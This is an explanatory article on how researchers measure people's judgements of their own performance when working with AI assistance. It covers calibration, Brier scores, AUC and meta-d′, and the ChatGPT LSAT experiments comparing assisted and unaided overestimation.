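# Measuring whether people know how well they performed with AI assistance

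## What does it mean to know how well you did with AI help?

People who work with an AI system produce answers, essays and computer programs that are partly their own work and partly the AI's. How well they can judge that mixed work is a question about metacognition, the monitoring and judging of one's own thinking and performance. Psychologists have measured people's judgements of their unaided work for well over half a century. Judgements of work done with a chatbot are a newer subject, and they are harder to measure because people can be wrong about more things.

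Suppose a person answers 20 multiple-choice logic questions using a chatbot. Afterwards she believes that she got 17 right, but she actually got 13. These figures are close to the averages reported in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), for which 246 people used ChatGPT to answer questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

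### What there is to misjudge

She overestimated her score with the chatbot by four questions. The reason is less clear. She may have thought the chatbot was almost always right and passed its answers along, or she may have known it was unreliable and trusted herself to catch its mistakes. It is also unclear whether she knows how many points the chatbot added, or how she would have done without it.

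A person can misjudge four things: her assisted performance (the quality of the joint result), the AI's reliability, how much the AI helped, and her unaided performance (what she could do without it). Fernandes and colleagues asked participants about all but the help, which can be calculated by subtracting their estimate of unaided performance from their estimate of assisted performance.

| What people judged | Average belief (out of 20) | Actual average |
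|---|---|---|
| Joint result | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| The AI on its own | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Themselves without the AI | 11.6 | 9.5 (other people) |
| Points gained from the AI | 4.9 | 3.5 (by comparison with other people) |

Some of these numbers are softer than they look. The participants never took the test alone, so the 9.5 comes from 3,543 other people who had answered the same questions without help in an earlier study. The belief about the chatbot has a different flaw. The answers vary more than is possible on a scale from 0 to 20, so some participants must have typed a number above 20. (In the two score groups where the spread is plausible, the averages were 17.7 and 18.0, so the damage is probably small.)

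Even so, the four errors differ in size. People seem to have overestimated both their assisted and their unaided scores. The gain from using the chatbot is the difference between the two, so the errors partly cancel. People overestimated their assisted score by about 3.5 points, but the gain by only 1.4. They also thought the chatbot alone would have done at least as well as the two did together. When people overrate their own work, much of the error may therefore come from overrating the chatbot rather than from vanity.

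AI can also help by saving time, and a person may judge the quality of their work correctly but be wrong about whether the AI saved them time.

Confidence in a tool and confidence in oneself are easy to confuse because both can lead to the same questionnaire score. In *Between Alarms and Scheduling* (2026), an experiment on remembering to send an email, people who could schedule the message in advance were more confident that it would go out than people with no reminder. Their confidence reflected trust in the software and did not measure how well they judged their own memory.

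### Self-estimates, item confidence and reliance

A self-estimate is a person's judgement of how well they did on a whole task, such as "17 of the 20". When it exceeds the actual score, the difference is overestimation. Item confidence is a person's rating of how likely each answer is to be right.

Item confidence can be judged on two separate qualities, calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the example of someone who reports 75% confidence over many questions and is well calibrated if 75% of those answers are correct. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones, regardless of how confident the person is on average.

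Suppose that Ada and Ben each get 13 of 20 questions right. Ada rates her confidence in every answer at 65%. Her calibration is perfect, because 13 out of 20 is 65%, but her ratings can't help her find her seven mistakes. Ben rates all his right answers at 95% and all his wrong ones at 85%. He is far too confident, since his ratings add up to about 18 right answers, but anyone who rechecked his seven least confident answers would find every error. The chatbot users in the LSAT experiment were a little like Ben, but much worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. On a slider from "unsure" (0) to "certain" (100), they averaged 82 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones.

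People rely on an AI when they accept its answer. Their reliance is appropriate when they accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A person can rely on a chatbot appropriately by luck, without good judgement, if they accept everything it says and it happens to be right.

### Fifty years of measuring overconfidence

The study of calibration owes much to weather forecasting. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, urged forecasters to attach a number to every prediction. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the research and found that weather forecasters were well calibrated, while people in most other experiments were overconfident.

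Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also ran their own experiments, many of them with two-option general-knowledge questions (a typical question of the period asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone). Across 16 experiments and sub-experiments, average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People were less confident on harder questions, but they didn't adjust enough, so they were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones. Expertise did not help much. Psychology graduate students were no better calibrated on psychology questions than on general knowledge when the two sets were equally hard for them.

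Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, asked which people are the overconfident ones. They argued that unskilled people carry a double burden, because the skills that produce a right answer are often the same skills that a person needs to recognise one. Somebody who can't write a grammatical sentence is badly placed to spot an ungrammatical one. In one of their studies 45 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question logic test built from LSAT practice material. Students in the bottom quarter got 9.6 right and believed they had 14.2. Those in the top quarter got 16.9 and believed they had 14.0. (How much of this pattern is a statistical artefact remains in dispute.)

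Averaged over all 45 students, the estimated score was close to the actual one, at 13.3 right compared with 12.9. Yet the same students ranked themselves too high, on average putting their test scores at the 61st percentile of their class, when the true average is the 50th by definition.

The ChatGPT users got almost the same number right but believed they had three more. Comparing the two groups proves very little, because the ChatGPT users were a paid online sample tested some 25 years after the other group, a psychology class.

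That a person can be right about a score and wrong about a rank is one reason why "overconfidence" is a slippery word. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had used it for three different mistakes:

- **Overestimation** is thinking that one did better than one did. A student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right and got three.
- **Overplacement** is ranking oneself too high against others. A student thinks hers is the best score in the class, and half the class beat her.
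- **Overprecision** is being too sure that a belief is accurate. Asked for a range that they are 90% certain contains the length of the Nile, people give ranges so narrow that, over many such questions, fewer than half contain the true value.

Confidence ratings on individual items don't cleanly separate overestimating one's performance from being too certain of what one knows. Someone who is 95% sure of answers that are right 65% of the time is doing both, and her ratings can't show how much each contributes to the error. Moore and Healy found that about three quarters of the studies on overestimation had used such ratings. Asking people to estimate their score on the whole test reduces the problem, so the two kinds of question are not interchangeable.

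Overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. People tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks but believe they did worse than others, and the reverse is true on easy tasks.

According to Moore and Healy, people have imperfect information about their own score after a quiz and worse information about everyone else's, so they rely on what they expected beforehand, especially when guessing about others. Someone who expects five out of ten and gets two might guess three for herself and four for the rest of the class. She has overestimated her score and placed herself below average, but both guesses were reasonable given what she knew, so wishful thinking isn't needed to explain them.

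The LSAT participants who used a chatbot expected to score 16.0 before they began, scored 13.0, and afterwards estimated their score at 16.5. Under Moore and Healy's model, if their impression of how they did had been noisy but unbiased, their estimate should have fallen between the score they expected and the score they got. It was instead half a point above the score they expected. That difference is small, but under the model it means their impression was too favorable as well as noisy.

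### What generative AI adds

Kruger and Dunning's double burden assumes that the person who recognises a good answer also produced it, an assumption that fails when a chatbot helps produce the answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a conceptual synthesis of the recent literature, starts from this point and argues that a novice with AI assistance can hand in work that looks like an expert's, because part of the competence is in the machine. Two people may then submit identical work but differ greatly in how well they understand it, and so in whether they could find an error in it or manage without the AI.

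*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023; presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2024) compares the user to a manager who delegates to a team. A manager has to know what she wants, break it into pieces to hand over, judge what comes back, and decide whether to delegate in the first place. Each of these tasks takes metacognition that a person doing the job by hand can often skip. Someone writing an email to a senior colleague may get the tone right without thinking about it, but to get the same email from a chatbot, she may have to notice that tone matters and say so.

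Their argument bears most directly on self-knowledge when people judge the AI's output. Generative AI shifts work from producing things to evaluating them, so users need a fair idea of how well they evaluate. Feedback is hard to interpret because a poor answer may come from a vague prompt, a task the system does badly, or chance, since the system can answer the same request differently each time. Users who can't tell these causes apart don't know whether to lower their opinion of the AI or of their own prompting. Much everyday output, such as an email, also has no answer key to check it against.

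The evidence for this argument was only suggestive. Tankelevitch and colleagues acknowledged that the studies linking self-confidence to reliance had used older systems that give a recommendation or a classification, and that nobody had yet measured and manipulated self-confidence in the same way with generative AI. The user studies they drew on also had mixed results on over-reliance. In one, programming students repeatedly edited suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and then abandoned them, which looked like over-reliance. In another, novice programmers showed no sign of it.

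### Checking, deferring and stopping

People mostly can't see how good their work is while they are doing it, so they act on how sure they feel.

In memory research, for example, people decide whether to set themselves a reminder by how good they think their memory is, regardless of how good it actually is. *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* (2019) compared people who were told how to set reminders with people who were left to think of the idea themselves. In both groups, people with less confidence in their memory were more likely to use reminders.

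Confidence also seems to affect how much people defer to an AI. In a chess study that Tankelevitch and colleagues describe, players' confidence in themselves, but not their confidence in the AI, predicted how much they relied on its advice. Overconfidence in themselves can therefore lead people to use an AI too little. Koch cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have taken. People who overrate the chatbot are more likely to rely on it too much, so predicting what "overconfident" users will do requires knowing which of the four judgements is wrong.

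How well people choose which answers to check depends more on their sensitivity than on their average confidence. A person with time to recheck five answers out of 20 will sensibly pick the five she doubts most. If she feels almost as sure of her wrong answers as of her right ones, that choice is not much better than picking at random.

People also rely on their sense of how well they have done when they decide whether to stop. In research on reasoning problems, people settled for less confidence the longer a problem took, even when they could answer "I don't know". Tankelevitch and colleagues cite this research and suspect that long AI output has a similar effect because it is tiring to evaluate. An inflated self-estimate can make people stop too early even when they aren't tired. Suppose someone believes that 17 of her 20 answers are right, when only 13 are. If she goes back and corrects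 three mistakes, she has good reason to think she has finished, although four mistakes remain.

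## How is self-knowledge measured?

Suppose Ada and Ben take a new test and each get 14 of 20 questions right. Ada again gives every answer the same confidence, this time 70%. Ben says 95% on each of his 14 right answers and 65% on each of his six wrong ones. Afterwards, Ada estimates that she got 14 right, and Ben estimates that he got 17.

Which of them knows more about their own performance depends on the measure. (The rest of this section explains the ones in the table.)

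| Measure | Ada | Ben | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-estimate minus score | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0 | +16 points | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

As in the earlier example, Ada isn't overconfident but can't find her mistakes, while Ben is overconfident but could find all of his.

### Self-estimates and average confidence

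With E for a person's self-estimate and S for her actual score:

$$\text{overestimation} = E - S$$

Some researchers reverse the subtraction. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with AI assistants, reports people's actual scores on a final test minus the scores they predicted, so its positive numbers mean that people underestimated themselves.

A group's average error can hide large individual errors. If half the participants overestimate their scores by four questions and the other half underestimate by four, the average error is zero, but the mean absolute error, which ignores the direction of each error, is four.

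A single estimate also can't show how a person arrived at it. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of people who rate their own memory from 1 to 10. Those who rate it too highly may be reluctant to admit to a poor memory, or they may not notice what they forget, and one rating can't show which. Ada could have got her estimate exactly right without reading the questions, if she knew that she usually gets about 70% on tests like this.

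With a rating for every answer, researchers can calculate mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)$$

Here c is the confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Ben's mean confidence is 86% and his accuracy is 70%, so his bias is 16 points.

"Bias" has another meaning in laboratory research on metacognition, where most researchers measure it as average confidence, without subtracting accuracy (Romanazzi, Pasini and colleagues, 2026, *Building worlds of your own*). By that definition, a tool that makes people 10 points more accurate and 10 points more confident increases their bias, although they are no more overconfident than before.

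### Calibration error

Ben is slightly underconfident when he is right and wildly overconfident when he is wrong. The two errors partly cancel in his 16 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) stops errors at different confidence levels from cancelling. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. She then ignores the signs of the gaps and averages them, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

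$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

All 14 answers in Ben's 95% bin are right, so his confidence and accuracy differ by 5 points. All six answers in his 65% bin are wrong, a gap of 65 points. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is 23 points, or 0.23.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people were overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports mean confidence minus accuracy.

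The result also depends on the bins. With one bin from 50% to 100%, Ben's two errors would cancel again and his ECE would fall to 0.16. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can conceal opposite errors within a bin.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because luck creates gaps when a bin holds few answers. Suppose someone rates four answers at 70% and each really does have a 70% chance of being right. Her calibration is perfect, but her share of right answers can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so there is always a gap, which averages about 19 points. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the number of answers, which leaves very few bins for a 20-question test.

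The size of this statistical error changes with accuracy too. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) shows mathematically, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, that the error shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A chatbot that helps people get more answers right could therefore lower their measured calibration error without improving their calibration. Machine-learning researchers developed ECE for systems they can test on thousands of examples, but studies such as *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) now apply it to the self-confidence of people who make decisions with AI.

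Even a perfect ECE may not mean much. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) distinguish stronger and weaker forms of calibration by how finely they divide the cases. Ada's calibration is of the weakest form, which puts all cases in one group. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated in this sense.

### The Brier score

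The Brier score, from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting, is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Ada scores 0.3² = 0.09 on each right answer and 0.7² = 0.49 on each wrong one, for an average of 0.21. Ben scores almost 0 on each right answer and 0.65² ≈ 0.42 on each wrong one, for an average of about 0.13. He does better than Ada even though he is overconfident.

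Paying people according to this score rewards honest ratings. If a person believes her answer has a probability p of being right and she reports c, her expected score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². This is lowest, and therefore best, when c equals p, so she can't gain by overstating or understating her confidence.

Researchers can split the Brier score into three parts, as Fleming and Lau explain:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{outcome variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j(c_j-\bar{y}_j)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j(\bar{y}_j-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

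Here j indexes the confidence levels that a person used, nⱼ is the number of answers at level j, and ȳⱼ is the share of those answers that are right. The plain ȳ is overall accuracy. The calibration part penalizes stated confidence that differs from the share of right answers at that level. Resolution rewards sorting answers into groups that differ in accuracy, whatever confidence the person states for each group.

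| | Outcome variance | + Calibration | − Resolution | = Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Ben's errors are all in calibration, and someone else could fix them. If a researcher read his 95% as 100% and his 65% as 0%, his Brier score would be zero, which is perfect. This wouldn't help Ada, because she always gives the same number. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes the same point about AI models. Developers can often correct a model's calibration after training, but they typically have to change the model or its training to make its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

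Brier scores are misleading when accuracy differs, because the outcome variance depends only on accuracy. Someone who gets 19 of 20 right and rates every answer at 95% has a Brier score of 0.05, much better than Ben's, but she knows no more than Ada about which of her answers is wrong. Scores of this type also depend on how confident people are in general. In *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice* (Ershadmanesh, Gholamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two slot machines and rated their confidence, and a Brier-type score correlated at 0.77 with average confidence.

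### AUC

AUC uses only the order of the confidence ratings. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Ada and Ben each have 14 × 6 = 84 such pairs. Ben's right answer has the higher rating in all 84, so his AUC is 1. All of Ada's pairs are ties, so hers is 0.5. If Ben had also given 95% to two of his wrong answers, 56 pairs would be in the right order and 28 would be tied, so his AUC would be 0.83.

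The name stands for "area under the curve". To draw the curve, a researcher picks a confidence level as the cutoff between "sure" and "unsure", then plots the share of right answers that count as sure against the share of wrong answers that do. She repeats this for every level and joins the points. The area under the curve equals the number calculated from the pairs.

Ben could lower all his ratings by 30 points without changing his AUC, so AUC doesn't measure overconfidence. It also can't be calculated for someone without at least one right and one wrong answer, and people with AI help may make few mistakes. *Designing Against Deskilling* used a six-question final test, and even in the group without AI, it had to leave 64 of 146 people out of the AUC analysis because they got everything right or everything wrong.

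### Signal detection and meta-d′

A person's AUC tends to be higher on easier tasks, even if she is no better at monitoring herself. This follows from signal detection theory, a mathematical model of decisions based on noisy evidence.

In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (Double and Birney, 2024), people saw two squares of dots for 160 milliseconds, one with 45 dots and one with 55, and had to say which side had more. In the model, each flash leaves an impression, a single number that tends to be positive when the right side has more dots and negative when the left side does. Because the impressions are noisy, they form two overlapping bell curves, one for each kind of flash. The person answers "right" whenever the impression is above a cut-off called the criterion.

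The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). A researcher can work it out from the answers:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is how often the person says "right" when the right side has more dots, and F is how often she says "right" when it doesn't. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means she is guessing. If she has no preference for either side, a d′ of 1 means about 69% of her answers are correct, and a d′ of about 1.6 means 79% are, which is what Double and Birney's participants averaged in one experiment without rating their confidence.

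In this model, confidence depends on how far the impression is from the cut-off. Mistakes happen when noise pushes an impression to the wrong side, usually not far past the cut-off, so people tend to be less confident in their wrong answers. Someone who used all the evidence behind her answers to rate her confidence would have an AUC of about 0.67 on a task where she gets 70% right, and about 0.86 on one where she gets 90% right. She introspects equally well on both tasks, but the easier one gives her better evidence.

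Meta-d′ corrects for this by working backwards. The researcher takes a person's confidence ratings and asks what d′ an ideal observer, who loses no evidence, would need in order to produce them. Because meta-d′ and d′ are in the same units, she can divide one by the other:

$$M\text{-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

Fleming and Lau call this ratio metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the ratings contain as much information as the answers, and a ratio of 0.7 means 30% of the evidence was lost between the answer and the rating.

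Ada's meta-d′ is zero. Ben doesn't fit the model, because someone who could always tell when he was wrong on a two-option test would switch to the other answer. Ben must know something that didn't influence his answers. That would be strange if he had worked alone, but less so if he took his answers from a chatbot.

### How well the measures work

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on six large datasets, all from experiments in which people made simple visual choices between two options. To check that the measures respond to self-knowledge, Rahnev lowered the recorded confidence on a few right answers and raised it on a few wrong ones, and all 17 scores fell as expected.

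Task difficulty had a very large effect on several of them. Between the hardest and easiest conditions, AUC rose by 2.3 standard deviations and meta-d′ by 2.5. The M-ratio fell by only about 0.2, so dividing by d′ removes most of the effect of difficulty. Some researchers subtract d′ from meta-d′ instead, but this overcorrects, and the difference fell by about 0.6. An earlier comparison, *Measuring metacognitive performance*, also found that the ratio does much better than the difference, although neither is fully independent of performance.

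Short tests are a bigger obstacle for research on AI. Rahnev calculated each person's scores twice, from odd-numbered and from even-numbered trials, and checked whether they agreed. The average correlation was 0.86 with 100 trials but 0.42 with 50. Scores also changed from day to day. Even with 400 trials, the M-ratio's reliability across days was 0.42, compared with more than 0.86 for average confidence. People's overall confidence seems to be a fairly stable trait, but how well their confidence tracks their mistakes is hard to measure for any individual.

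Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person, and 400 for studies of individual differences. With 20 questions, researchers can compare the average AUC of two large groups, but they can't say much about which participants have good insight. (These figures come from perception, and Rahnev expects but hasn't shown that they carry over to tasks such as reasoning.)

The M-ratio is Rahnev's recommended default, but it suits few studies of chatbots. It works only for questions with two options, becomes unstable when people do little better than guessing, and comes out too high when easy and hard questions are mixed. Fernandes and colleagues used LSAT questions, which have five options, and reported AUC instead. A newer family of measures uses information theory instead of bell curves. In a face-matching test, *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* found that these measures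 agreed closely with the M-ratio.

### Hard tasks, easy tasks and ceilings

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found the hard-easy effect with quiz questions: people were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The effect also appears within a single experiment in *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), where participants faced three levels of increasing difficulty. They underestimated their chances of passing the first level, which 87% of them passed, and overestimated their chances on the two harder levels.

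Language models' confidence also changes less than their accuracy. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and to say how likely the guess was to be close. On average, the models gave a 34% chance that their guess was within one year, when the true probability was 10%. They gave an 81% chance that it was within 20 years, when the true probability was 92%. So vanity doesn't seem necessary for the effect, although the models did learn from human writing.

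For AI assistance this creates a problem of plain arithmetic. Suppose that a person's confidence moves half as much as her accuracy:

$$\text{confidence} = 40 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{accuracy}$$

A person might answer 50% of questions correctly with 65% confidence, which makes her 15 points overconfident. If a chatbot raises her accuracy to 80% and her confidence also rises to 80%, her overconfidence disappears, even though she judges her work just as she did before.

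The arithmetic can also hide a real change. If her confidence with the chatbot were 95%, she would still be 15 points overconfident, so a researcher who looked only at bias would see no effect. But her usual way of judging predicts confidence 15 points lower at that level of accuracy.

High scores cause a further problem because nobody can guess that they got more than 20 out of 20. Someone who scored 13 can overestimate by up to seven questions, but someone who scored 19 can overestimate by only one. Suppose that people's guesses are equally likely to land anywhere within three questions of their true score, except that any guess above 20 becomes 20. People who scored 13 will be right on average, while those who scored 19 will seem to underestimate themselves by almost half a question, only because their highest guesses were lowered to 20. Fernandes and colleagues dealt with this in their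 statistical model by treating values of 20 as censored, meaning "20 or more".

### How the question is asked

Positions on the slider from "unsure" to "certain" that Fernandes and colleagues used can't be read as probabilities. On a question with five options, a guess has a 20% chance of being right, but one person who is guessing might reasonably put the slider at 0, and another might put it in the middle to mean "it could go either way".

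Fleming and Lau point out that a rating of "4" means little outside the experiment, whereas a researcher can check a stated probability of 0.7 against how often the person is right. Overconfidence, ECE and the Brier score can be calculated only from probabilities. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it can also be calculated from slider positions. Comparing two groups' average slider positions is valid only if both groups use the slider in the same way, and people may mean something different by "certain" when they are rating a chatbot's answer.

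Asking about confidence can also change how people perform. In one of Double and Birney's experiments with the dots, people were correct 79% of the time when they chose between "left" and "right". Accuracy fell to 71% when they had to choose between "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right". When they chose a side first and rated their confidence afterwards, accuracy was 80%, about the same as without a confidence question.

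Across earlier studies, though, rating confidence afterwards sometimes slightly improved accuracy, sometimes slightly reduced it and sometimes had no effect. The wording may explain part of this. In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, Double and Birney (2019) gave one group an irrelevant rating question and another group the same question with the word "confident" in it. Adding the word changed performance, and removing it from real confidence ratings eliminated the effect. Rating may also make people more careful. *Rating our certainty* describes an experiment in which people who rated their confidence waited for more evidence before deciding.

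In a chatbot study, asking people to rate their confidence after every question might remind them to check the answer, which they might not do at home. Researchers can test for this effect by randomly assigning some participants to give no ratings. *Metacognitive Monitoring Predicts and Enhances Emotion Management Knowledge* used this design with 200 people, half of whom took a test of emotional knowledge without rating their confidence.

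### When the answer came from an adviser

Ershadmanesh and colleagues explain that meta-d′ is based on the assumption that a person rates her confidence using all the information behind her choice and nothing else. This assumption fails when a chatbot supplies the answer, because accuracy then depends largely on the chatbot's ability, while the confidence ratings depend largely on how well the user can judge the answer.

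Suppose a user accepts every answer from a chatbot, and her ratings correspond to a meta-d′ of 0.8. If the chatbot gets 69% of two-option questions right, d′ is 1 and her M-ratio is 0.8. If a new version gets 84% right and her meta-d′ stays at 0.8, d′ rises to 2 and her M-ratio drops to 0.4. Her metacognitive efficiency would appear to have halved only because the chatbot improved.

The ratio can also go above 1. A user may suspect that a chatbot's answer is wrong but submit it because she can't think of a better one. Like Ben, she then has doubts that her answer doesn't show. Two of the newer measures in Rahnev's comparison can't represent this case, because they assume that confidence never contains more information than the decision.

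AUC still measures how well a person's confidence picks out the mistakes in the joint work, but it doesn't show where that ability comes from. If a chatbot writes "I'm not certain" when it is likely to be wrong, a user who simply matches her ratings to the chatbot's stated confidence will have a high AUC without having judged anything herself. A researcher could test for this by removing the chatbot's expressions of doubt for some participants.

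AUC may also fall with AI help even if people monitor themselves as well as before. A chatbot can prevent many of the obvious mistakes that a person would have made and felt unsure about. A larger share of the remaining mistakes are then convincing ones that both the person and the chatbot missed, and these are harder for anyone to spot.

### What a causal claim needs

To show that people overestimate their work while using AI, a researcher needs only one group. To show that AI causes the overestimation, she needs to know how much similar people overestimate without it:

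$$\text{effect of AI} = (E-S)_{\text{with AI}} - (E-S)_{\text{without AI}}$$

If AI users overestimate by three questions and unaided people by three as well, AI has added nothing.

A study should randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, so that the unaided people form a concurrent control group. If participants choose for themselves, those who use a chatbot may have been more confident, or less able, to begin with. A comparison group borrowed from another study, like the one in Fernandes and colleagues' first study, has a similar weakness, because its members may have differed in motivation or in many other ways. Fernandes and colleagues' second study, with 452 people, had its own group without AI and paid participants for judging their performance accurately.

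Both groups need the same questions, since the hard-easy effect can produce a difference by itself. Even then, the group with AI will usually get more of them right, and this difference in accuracy brings back the hard-easy effect. To handle this, the researcher can include questions of widely varying difficulty, plot confidence against accuracy for each group, and compare people with and without AI at the same level of accuracy. The formula above shows whether AI changes how much people overestimate, and the plot helps to show whether they judge their work differently or are just getting more of it right.

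The wording of the question should also match between groups. In the earlier research that Fernandes and colleagues used for comparison, people were asked how many of the 20 problems they thought they had solved correctly. The ChatGPT users got the same question with "Using the AI" added at the front. Those words might prompt people to think about how good ChatGPT is instead of how the test went. If the wording differs between groups, researchers can't separate its effect from the effect of the AI.

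Fernandes and colleagues required the AI group to send ChatGPT at least one message for every problem, so their results concern people who must use a chatbot. People who can choose might ask for help only on questions they find hard. In online studies, the control group may also have a chatbot open in another window, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

Ideally, everyone then takes a second test without AI and estimates their score on it. Researchers can compare these estimates with the actual scores to see how well people judge what they can do alone, which a single assisted test can't show. The second test also shows whether any overconfidence disappears without the chatbot or whether people come to see the chatbot's ability as their own.

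## Are people worse judges of their own work with AI than without it?

On the evidence so far, people overestimate their work about as much without AI as with it. In the best test, the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, people who answered law-school logic questions with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions out of 20, and those who worked alone overestimated theirs by 3.9. In experiments on other tasks, people overestimated their work in some cases and underestimated it in others, and a stronger chatbot could lead people to underestimate rather than overestimate their work.

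### The ChatGPT experiments

Participants in both studies saw each question on the left of the screen and a ChatGPT window on the right. The chatbot ran GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In one question, an author argues that lie detectors are worthless against people who know they are lying, and the participant has to pick which of five options the author implied.

Participants could click a button to copy the question and its options, and many did little more than paste them into the chat. The 246 participants in Study 1 sent 11,944 messages, about 2.4 per question, but only 3,074 remained after the researchers removed those that mostly repeated the question. When asked how they had used the chatbot, 59% described relying on it heavily, and another 22% said they had worked out their own answers and used it as a check.

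Participants scored 12.98 on average but believed they had scored 16.50. ChatGPT alone did slightly better, averaging 13.65 over 100 runs, although 55% of participants scored 14 or more. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to which of their answers were wrong, with an average AUC of only 0.62. For 36 of the 246, it was no better than chance.

Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these participants and to the 3,543 unaided people from the earlier study. The estimated upward bias in people's self-estimates was 0.45 with ChatGPT and 0.23 without it, on the model's own scale. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that ChatGPT about doubled the bias.

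### What the group without AI shows

For Study 2, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had half of them work without AI. They promised everyone a bonus for a self-estimate close to the actual score. (In the end they paid all participants the same 50 pence.) After exclusions, the preprint reports these averages:

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) | Difference |
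|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 | +3.60 |
| Self-estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 | +3.51 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 | −0.09 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86.0 | 77.6 | +8.4 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 82.6 | 73.0 | +9.5 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 | +0.01 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 questions and their self-estimates by 3.5. People without ChatGPT also overestimated their scores, by nearly four questions, which suggests that ChatGPT did not cause the overestimation.

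Fernandes and colleagues don't give a confidence interval for the difference between the two gaps. A rough one, calculated here, follows from their test statistics. Dividing each group's average overestimation by its t statistic gives the standard error, which is 3.82/18.33 ≈ 0.21 with ChatGPT and 3.91/11.81 ≈ 0.33 without. The approximate 95% interval is then

$$(3.82-3.91)\pm 1.96\sqrt{0.21^2+0.33^2}\;\approx\;-0.09\pm 0.77$$

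or about −0.9 to +0.7 questions. So ChatGPT might have reduced overestimation by almost a question, or added up to 0.7 of one. Even at that upper end, it would account for less than a fifth of the 3.8 questions by which its users overestimated.

The statistical model fitted to the two groups in Study 2 also gave similar estimates of bias, 0.63 with ChatGPT and 0.75 without, a difference well within the uncertainty. Most of the change from Study 1 came from the unaided people, whose bias was 0.23 in the earlier sample and 0.75 in the new one. This means the earlier sample overestimated their scores by roughly one to two questions and the new group by almost four, though their actual scores were nearly the same (9.45 and 9.71). The people themselves, the wording of the question or the promised bonus may explain the change. Someone who compared the ChatGPT users only with the earlier sample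 would have attributed their higher bias to AI.

The bonus doesn't seem to have made ChatGPT users estimate their scores more accurately. They overestimated by 3.5 questions in Study 1, without a bonus, and by 3.8 in Study 2, with one. This is weak evidence against the idea that they overestimated simply because they hadn't bothered to think about their scores.

### How far to trust the comparison

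There is little sign that the unaided group secretly used a chatbot. They scored only a quarter of a question higher than the 3,543 people in the earlier sample, who took their test before ChatGPT existed.

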